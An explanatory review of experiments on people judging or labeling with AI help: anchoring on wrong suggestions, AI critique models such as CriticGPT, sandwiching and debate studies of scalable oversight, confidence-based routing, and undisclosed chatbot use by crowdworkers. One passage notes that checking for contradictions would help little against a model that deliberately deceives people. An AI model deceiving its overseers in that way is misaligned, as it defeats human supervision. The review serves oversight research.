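On these estimates, experienced radiologists adopted fewer suggestions and were right more often when they judged for themselves, so their final answers were much better when the suggestion was wrong. But they also had more accuracy to lose, so a wrong suggestion was not much less harmful to them. It lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by about 30 percentage points for inexperienced readers, 32 for the moderately experienced and 26 for the very experienced. Kim and colleagues' specialists showed no measurable shift, but there were only three of them.

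When the AI's suggestions were correct, mammography readers at all three experience levels scored between 80% and 82%. A hospital that tested its readers only on such cases would see almost no difference between novices and veterans.

Experience probably helps most when the evidence is on the screen and the expert knows the pattern, as when a neuroradiologist recognizes a harmless loop in an artery. But a physician checking a drafted reply may have to open the patient's chart to notice a mistake. Biro and colleagues' participants were fully qualified and still missed most of the errors.

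### Which errors survive review

People often miss errors that look plausible on a quick check. They missed small errors in EduPanel's scores more often than large ones, and wrong provisions close to the correct one misled more people than absurd ones. Errors that break a rule without looking odd are also hard to catch, such as the emissions figures that violated the definitions.

Omissions are also difficult because a reviewer needs their own idea of what the reply should contain to notice missing advice, whereas a false statement gives them something to doubt. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, makes this point about drafts that leave out something important. The same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so review can work very well. It probably helps that a transcript can be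 compared with what the speaker said, while a drafted reply to a patient has no original to check against.

When AI software misses something on an image, the reader likewise has nothing to question. Kim and colleagues did not test this, though several of their radiologists trusted the software not to miss aneurysms. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them, and readers spent less time looking at those cases. The 32-point drop measures the harm from assistance only if the 71% comes from unaided reading of the same images.

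Reviewers miss some errors because they don't know the subject well enough. In Dong and colleagues' study, one video about cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, before seeing any AI output, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake.

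## AI critiques and arguments shown to people judging answers

EduPanel's comment on the cell-division video pointed out a mistake that twelve experts had missed but that anyone with a biology textbook could confirm in a minute. Researchers hope AI critics can give this kind of help. If confirming a flaw is generally easier than finding it, people could use a critic's comments to judge work they could not judge alone. This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks where unaided human judgment is no longer good enough.

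But a critic's comment is also a suggestion, and a rater who can't confirm it or doesn't try has to take it on trust. The hope therefore depends on how often people check the comments and how well they tell good ones from bad ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an early test in 2022.

### Flaws that raters can confirm

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise short summaries, using human-written critiques as examples. If a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, for instance, a good critique might add that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could copy into their list with a click and edit.

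For part of the test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded the flaw. Raters working alone found it 27% of the time, compared with 45% for raters shown AI critiques. Raters with critiques also listed about 50% more flaws overall and took only slightly longer.

The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether the flaws that raters listed were real. They accepted 73% of the flaws listed by unaided raters and 71% of those listed by raters who saw AI critiques, so the critiques hardly changed the proportion that were false. But raters who saw critiques listed more flaws. The paper's figures imply that false ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while real ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

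Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, so they were mostly choosing among the model's comments. A critique model can help raters only with flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise some flawed summaries without producing a critique that explained the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

### CriticGPT and its human editors

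Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried the same idea on code with CriticGPT, a stronger model trained with RLHF instead of imitation. To create training and test data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT's reward model.

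CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted for a critique each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

Inserted bugs may differ from the ones a model makes by itself, so the researchers also used code in which a rater had already noticed a mistake by ChatGPT. They compared critiques of this code from contractors alone, CriticGPT alone, and contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments already on their form. Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of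 unaided contractors.

The people in these teams therefore mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, deleting comments more often than adding them. This was useful, since CriticGPT alone never matched the teams' balance between thoroughness and false claims, even when the researchers changed how it selected comments to make it more cautious or more thorough. But a team that seldom adds comments will miss most of the bugs the critic misses. The contractors also didn't remove every false claim, and the teams' critiques contained more of them than critiques people wrote alone.

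Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to an unaided person's 63% of the time, and those of a person editing CriticGPT's critiques 60% of the time. Editing therefore did not clearly improve overall preference. Whether fewer false claims are worth the cost of the editor depends on how much damage false claims do in training. McAleese and colleagues could not say, because finding out would take a separate training run for each balance tested.

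Preference is also a weak measure of whether critiques help people judge correctly, and an appendix to the paper describes a better one. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the contest's tests, without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones and gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version.

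All these critics are GPT-4-family models or older, several generations behind today's models. A current critic would find many more bugs and probably invent fewer, leaving a human editor less to delete.

### What a critique does to a score

AI critiques that only point out faults can push raters' scores down. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, unaided raters gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 and found flaws in 54% of them. When raters saw critiques, the average fell to 4.9 and they found flaws in 78%. The lower scores may well be more accurate, but the experiment had no independent score to compare them with, and a rater who has just read eight complaints may mark down a good summary.

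McAleese and colleagues report a similar shift in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that one rater had called "flawless", then showed contractors the answers it flagged, along with its critiques. In 24% of these cases, contractors said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

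Better detection probably explains much of this difference, but the two sets of answers also differed because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious ones. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors of problems that weren't serious. Having other raters judge the same flagged answers without the critiques would remove the selection effect. Including some critiques known to be false would show how easily false critiques persuade raters. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and that a new bias consistent across labels could make RLHF worse.

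A small trial of scientific peer review suggests that a critique may influence scores even if it contains no score. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used a paper that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. The four original reviewers had scored the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four newly recruited researchers used it to score the paper, giving 5, 5, 5 and 6. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

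Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the four near the borderline. All four could have opened the paper itself, but only two did. All four found the work easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, disagreed and worried that the critique might be biased.

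The trial is far too small to show anchoring. It had one paper and four reviewers, all of whom saw the critique. The original scores date from after the paper's authors had replied to their reviewers, a step the trial left out. Wang and colleagues also chose the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when scoring it from its own critique, so the four reviewers were not simply guessing the model's score.

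### Exam questions with an unreliable assistant

Raters can also question an AI system rather than only read its comments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early test by Anthropic, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model without expert help, and the researchers then use experts or an existing answer key to assess how well they did. The participants are like people supervising a system that knows more than they do, except that someone can still check the result.

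Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that they knew to be unreliable. One group had exam questions from MMLU, a test that runs from school subjects to professional ones. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, from a dataset called QuALITY. The model's accuracy alone depended on how the researchers prompted it:

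| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Experts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57–66% | 75% | 90% |
| Story questions | 49% | 59–67% | 77% | 94% |

People using the model did much better than either people or the model alone. But each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person had done better alone than the model had. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the assistant. People supervising an AI system on questions that nobody can answer would not get that feedback.

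On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, going from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they had few ways to check them.

Bowman and colleagues' participants credited their questioning techniques. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking the full question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Others restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations about exam questions were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.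 There was no such pattern for the story questions.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy may account for part of the gain: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, because people naturally talk longer about harder questions. But some rough arithmetic shows that the strategy would be enough. With four options to choose from, a person who scores 57% probably knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time, their accuracy is

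$$0.43 + 0.57\times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

which is what Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation is generous, since it assumes that people always know when they know and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. For the story questions, it gives 72%, compared with an observed 77%. Participants could ask the assistant for a quotation there and look it up in the story, so some of them may have been checking its answers in earnest.

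If the gain on exam questions came from people knowing things the model didn't, it will shrink as models learn more. Good questioning might stay useful longer.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, and gave a probability each time. The instructions explained the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, and that the model was usually, but not always, right. On its own, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

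Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the answer the model gave when asked directly.

Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these (37.5%) correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have answered about 82% of the other 576 questions correctly, all of which the model had got right. They therefore gained 72 right answers by departing from the model and lost about 100, which left them less accurate than the model overall.

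Some of those 72 conversations owed little to the participants' judgment. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. The rest were mostly slips or lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would help much less with a model that made consistent mistakes or deliberately deceived people.

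Half of the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer, before they questioned the model. The arguments made them less deferential. They raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for participants who did not read the arguments. The arguments also made people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

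Overall, accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned tests found no clear benefit. Participants who read the arguments were also less well calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched the outcomes less closely. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). This is partly because the model was usually right. Someone who is very confident in a source that is right three times out of four will usually look better calibrated than someone who hesitates. With a less reliable model, the participants who read the arguments might have scored better, because they were more hesitant.

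### Research after seeing the answer

A few minutes with a chatbot gives people little chance to check an answer, so Recchia and colleagues designed their second study to make careful judgment much easier. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

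After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase for wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms one of GPT-4's claims may take this as support for its conclusion, even though the mistake lies elsewhere. The evidence online may also have been misleading for some questions, and would have led people to the wrong answer even if they had never seen GPT-4's.

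Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be productive.

Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Their scores were far more spread out, with a standard deviation of about six questions out of 48, compared with two or three for people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and they were recruited separately, but this is the pattern one would expect if GPT-4's answers raised the scores of the weakest participants and lowered those of the strongest.

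### A comparison with plain deference

Given these experiments, an assistance protocol (a set way of giving raters help) should do better than both unaided raters and accepting the model's answer every time. Beating unaided raters is too weak a test on its own, because people will nearly always do better with a helper that knows more than they do, since they can copy its answers.

Let $q$ be the model's accuracy. Let $r$ be the share of its wrong answers that assisted people put right, and $l$ the share of its right answers that they give up. Then

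$$\text{people's accuracy} - \text{model's accuracy} = r(1-q) - lq$$

People improve on the model only if

$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a model that is right 75% of the time, they have to correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they abandon its right answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the rates were about 37.5% and 18%, a ratio of only two. The table applies those two rates to other models:

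| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed to beat it | Accuracy of people at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 75% | 3 | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 78% |
| 95% | 19 | 80% |

The same people would have beaten a model that was right 60% of the time. People would presumably defer more to a better model, so the last two rows exaggerate how much accuracy they would lose. But they would then also correct fewer of its errors, and the ratio they need keeps rising as the model improves. This fits Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. The review found that combining people with an AI system usually beat either alone when the people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better.

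Much of the research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, used an easier baseline than the AI system's own accuracy. Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who always accepted its answer would score only 50%. A deployed model normally argues for the answer it prefers, which is usually right, so always accepting its answer is a harder baseline to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using any protocol had beaten that baseline with an up-to-date model. Google DeepMind's comparison of several forms of assistance, including a debate, reports how accurate the AI system was on its own, so readers can make the comparison themselves.

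A protocol that fails this test can still be useful for finding errors. Participants who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, so using them as a source of answers added cost with no measurable gain in accuracy. But they corrected some of the model's mistakes, which made them a better check on it than people who simply accept its answers.

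People who never see the model's answers may be an even better check, as they were in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment when the system was wrong and had low confidence.

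## What to show the rater, and when

Human raters can help most on items where an AI system is unsure, so a project can let the system label the items it is confident about and have raters judge the rest. The project then has to decide how much of the system's work to show raters, and whether to show it before or after they answer. Jain and colleagues tested both this division of items and different ways of showing raters the AI's work, on a task where the AI was better than most raters.

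### Routing items by the AI's confidence

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

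That verdict can change from one run to the next, and the researchers used the variation to measure confidence. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, threw out runs with badly formatted output (which left about 33 on average) and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence is then

$$c=\frac{\text{runs that gave the most common verdict}}{\text{all valid runs}}$$

With two possible verdicts, the confidence $c$ lies between 0.5 and 1. If 30 of 33 runs end in "Accurate", $c$ is 0.91 and the AI's verdict is kept. If only 20 do, $c$ is 0.61, which is below the cut-off of 0.62, so the majority verdict of unassisted people replaces the AI's.

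Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive:

$$\text{gain}=\text{share of items sent to people}\times(\text{people's accuracy}-\text{AI's accuracy})$$

Both accuracies here are for the routed items alone. People beat the AI by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences routed to them, which made up 14.6% of the total. Routing therefore raises overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points (some 30 sentences), to 89.3%. People's lower accuracy on the whole set doesn't affect this result, because their answers count only where the AI is not confident.

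Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high, though a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. A more serious limitation is that the AI is sometimes confident and wrong. The published figures imply that it made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were in sentences that were not passed to a person.

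### Quotations without a verdict

The people who judge the low-confidence sentences could also see the AI's work, but on these sentences the AI is less accurate than they are. To find out whether any of its output still helps, Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with no help at all, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for the most informative comparisons:

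| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row and doesn't appear in the paper. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, so the overall gain was small and not statistically significant. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy fell in these cases even though the screen warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

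Raters who saw quotations had to draw their own conclusions. The quotations may have been accurate and relevant even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no measurable harm on those sentences. Raters who saw a complete case for each verdict were about as accurate as raters with no help. They had by far the most text to read and may have ignored it. In Recchia and colleagues' study, shorter arguments for both sides did help people on questions the model got wrong.

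Jain and colleagues describe quotations as the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, but the evidence for "only" is thin. Several other displays, including the verdict on its own, also helped significantly when the AI was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong, although the harm from some of them narrowly missed significance. The overall benefit of quotations (p = .023) is also less impressive because it was the best result of nine comparisons. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would give a result that strong about one time in five.

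The researchers then repeated the quotations display with more people to get enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted people.

Some of those two points probably came from practice. The repeat was open to people who had done the task before, while the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when the task was new. In a later wave with the same pool, individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, close to the 75.1% for people with quotations in the repeat. When the researchers ran the two conditions side by side in that later wave, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now clearly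 lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The practised raters may have learned where to look and which sources to trust, some of them by using the assistant in an earlier wave. Better pay had a similar but weaker effect. When Jain and colleagues offered some raters double their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy, quotations gave those raters no statistically significant advantage. The bonus also did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Beck and colleagues' smaller bonus had likewise made no consistent difference.

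All the displays slowed raters down, and search results and quotations were among the slowest, perhaps because raters opened the linked pages. The extra time may be worthwhile for new raters, who gained six points of accuracy, but not for practised raters, who gained none.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

A project can also show the AI's full answer but make raters commit to their own first. The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers found no significant differences among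 these last three designs and pooled them:

| Condition | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion delayed or on request | 27% | 57% |

Delaying the suggestions prevented many of the errors that wrong suggestions caused, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that participants in the delayed group were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The delayed group rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. They also found the system more complicated. Because of the pooling, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

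*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of having experts record their own answers before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight recorded their own findings first. Those who answered first matched the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. When the AI marked a finding as present, the radiologists who answered first agreed 65% of the time and the others 71%.

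The eight radiologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the two groups. Both groups took a little over three minutes per image, so answering first does not seem to have added time here.

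People can anchor on their own first answer, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with their unfinished multiplications. Keeping an answer is sensible when there are good reasons for it, and some evidence suggests that people do so selectively. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching at one level of confidence would have about a 37% chance at one point higher. With 27 participants, the analysis can't settle whether their confidence was justified.

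The order also matters when raters see both the AI's conclusion and the material behind it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products from AI summaries and customer reviews. The summaries changed people's opinions more when shown before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Opinions about products have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show which order leads to better judgments. But it suggests that a project that shows raters both quotations and a verdict should put the quotations first.

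Duolingo uses an answer-first procedure for the speaker labels in *WhoSaidIt*. One trained annotator per language labels the texts, then a senior expert reviews some of the cases where the model disagrees and changes a label only if there is clear evidence for doing so. This makes good use of the model, because annotators in the company's earlier labeling were usually right when they applied a label but often missed around half of the texts that deserved one. The paper gives reduced anchoring as the reason for the procedure but has no comparison group, so it can't show how much anchoring the procedure prevented. The annotators also followed guidelines that experts had refined using patterns suggested by GPT-4o, so a model may have influenced what counts as a "serious" remark without suggesting any labels.

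If a project stores each rater's first answer separately from the final one, it has a blind label for every item and a record of which labels changed after the suggestion appeared. This is the most dependable benefit of having raters answer first, because no experiment is needed to establish it.

### Showing two suggestions that conflict

Showing the rater a second, conflicting suggestion makes it clear that one of the two is wrong, which may weaken the pull of the first. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested this with 178 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw the same model's predictions for the same 20 reviews, and 8 of those predictions were wrong. One group also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted. This group followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly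 less often than people who saw only that model's prediction and explanation.

The extra text alone doesn't explain the effect, because another group saw evidence for and against the prediction, all from the first model, and followed its errors more than the group with two models did. A conflicting suggestion from a second model seems to influence people more than a single model's evidence against its own prediction. However, overall accuracy did not change significantly. The experiment also had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether two conflicting suggestions are better than none.

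A dissenting AI adviser makes people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants made a prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, then saw advice from one or more AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and answered again. When three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had been right at first kept their answer only 21–42% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 60–75% when one adviser dissented. But when the majority was right and the participant had been wrong, a dissenter cut the rate of switching from 54–90% to 31–46%. With five advisers split three to two, the advice produced no significant gain in accuracy.

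Those splits arose naturally, and advisers probably disagree more on harder cases, so dissent alone may not explain the difference. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found a similar trade-off with second opinions from people. These opinions made participants less likely to follow incorrect AI advice, but mistaken ones also led participants to reject correct AI advice.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a labeling system in which two AI models transcribe entries from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. The system accepts any transcription the models agree on. When they differ, a person looks at the page image and both versions and decides. A second pair of models does the same with another person, and a final reviewer settles any remaining differences. On one test page with about 380 fields, the word error rate was 0.3%, compared with 4–14% for single models.

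According to Yi, showing people two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring, but he did not compare this with showing one output or none. One error from the test page suggests that the method may not always work. The page splits a name with a line-break hyphen, and the answer key gives the name as "Taibout". Both models in the first pair read "Taitbout", so no person checked it. In the second pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the person chose the first. The two pairs then agreed, and the mistake went into the final version. Yi blames unclear printing, which could mislead any reader. But a person choosing between two wrong readings may also be less inclined to look for a third.

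The main weakness of this design is that nobody sees the mistakes that models share. For the larger dataset, Yi had a person check 60 automatically accepted fields and found no errors. But a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%, or over 500 wrong fields among the roughly 11,000 that each pair of models accepted. The risk is probably lower for printed text, where models tend to misread different letters, than for judgments such as whether a remark is rude. Berzak and colleagues wanted people to check the items on which programs agree, which Yi's design leaves unchecked.

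### Keeping some raters blind

The surest protection against anchoring is to show some raters no suggestions, since a suggestion can't anchor someone who never sees it. A project still needs to test whether its blind raters are accurate enough to be worth paying, as they were on Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences.

It is safer to give some raters only blind items and others only assisted items than to have everyone alternate between the two. Someone who has spent a week reading a model's explanations may begin to apply its criteria to blind items too. None of these experiments measured that effect, so this is a precaution, but it takes little extra effort if the project has enough raters.

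The main expense is duplicate work. If a blind rater and an assisted rater both label an item, the project pays twice and then has to resolve their disagreements. The person who resolves them shouldn't know which label was AI-assisted, or they may side with the AI. On a large project, it makes sense to reserve double labeling for a random sample and for items where mistakes would be serious.

### A plan for 10,000 sentences

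Suppose a company wants to label 10,000 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate, to train a fact-checking model. It has an AI rater, a crowd of ordinary raters and a few expensive fact-checkers. If the AI rater performs like Jain and colleagues' system, it will have low confidence in its labels for about 1,460 sentences and high confidence in the other 8,540, of which it will mislabel about 650.

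Before the main work begins, the fact-checkers label 300 random low-confidence sentences and 400 random high-confidence ones, without seeing any AI output. A single random sample of 400 would contain only about 58 low-confidence sentences, too few to show reliably whether people label them better than the AI does.

**The AI labels the high-confidence sentences.** The fact-checkers' 400 labels measure how often it is confidently wrong, to within about 2.6 percentage points if the rate is near 8%. Ordinary raters would be poor auditors here because most of their objections would be their own mistakes. Jain and colleagues' paper gives two figures for the overall accuracy of majority votes in the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%, and both are lower than the AI's accuracy on the sentences it was confident about.

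**Five people rate each low-confidence sentence.** The company first gives the 300 checked sentences to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one working blind and the other with search results and quotations. If quotations help, new raters get them for the remaining 1,160 sentences. Once raters are practised, they work blind unless a new comparison shows that quotations still help them. No rater sees the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence before answering.

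The crowd will produce about 7,300 ratings. Raters in Jain and colleagues' repeat with quotations completed nearly 15 an hour, so the work would take about 490 hours. Unassisted raters completed 25 an hour on the full set. At that rate, five people judging all 10,000 sentences blind would need almost 2,000 hours in total, and their labels would probably be less accurate.

The company may also find from the 300 checked sentences that people no longer beat the AI when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues' AI rater is several generations old, and a current model may be more accurate than ordinary raters even on the sentences where it does worst. In that case, sending those sentences to the crowd would lower accuracy, and the company should instead pay fact-checkers to judge as many of them as it can afford.

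If the company also wants to report how accurate its AI rater is, it can't use the finished dataset, because more than 85% of the labels are the AI's own. It should use only the fact-checkers' 700 blind labels, weighting the low-confidence group at 14.6% and the high-confidence group at 85.4% to match their shares of the full set.

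## Undisclosed AI use by paid raters

The plan for 10,000 sentences depends on raters judging without seeing a model's answer. The company can keep suggestions out of its own labeling interface, but it can't easily stop a rater at home from pasting a sentence into a chatbot. A team that shows suggestions on purpose can measure their influence and correct for it, but when raters consult a chatbot secretly, the team will treat their answers as blind labels and have no reason to correct them.

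Secretly copying a model's answers inflates its score just as openly adopting its suggestions does. If a model agrees with unaided people on 60% of items, and raters copy a third of the supposedly blind labels from a chatbot that runs on the same model, measured agreement will rise to 73%.

### What a chatbot is worth to someone paid by the task

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per task, so every minute they save raises their hourly pay. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid $1 for a short summary they expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary after one minute would earn $60 an hour. Real savings are probably smaller. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), workers who admitted using ChatGPT took 22% less time than the others,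 which at a fixed price means about 28% more per hour.

Hourly pay weakens this incentive unless the rate falls when work runs long. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a British advert from Outlier, which recruits people to train AI models. The advert offered less than the minimum wage, and possibly even less during "project overtime phases".

Quality checks can make undisclosed AI use more tempting. If a project rejects work that differs from the majority or from its gold labels, an unsure rater may see a good chatbot's answer as the safest one to submit.

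### Summaries written by crowdworkers

Veselovsky and colleagues reran a 2019 task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers had to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The original study had examined how information gets lost when people summarize, so summaries by a machine would have been useless for it. The researchers estimated how many workers used a model as follows:

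1. They took 128 summaries that people had written for the 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, along with the 16 original abstracts.
2. They had ChatGPT write 320 summaries of the same abstracts.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. It was right about 99% of the time on summaries held back from training.
4. They ran the classifier on 46 new summaries, collected around June 1, 2023.
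5. They checked its verdicts against a record of each worker's keystrokes, including copying and pasting.

The classifier gave 21 summaries (46%) a better than even chance of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a chance above 98%. The often-quoted estimate of 33–46% comes from these two shares. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

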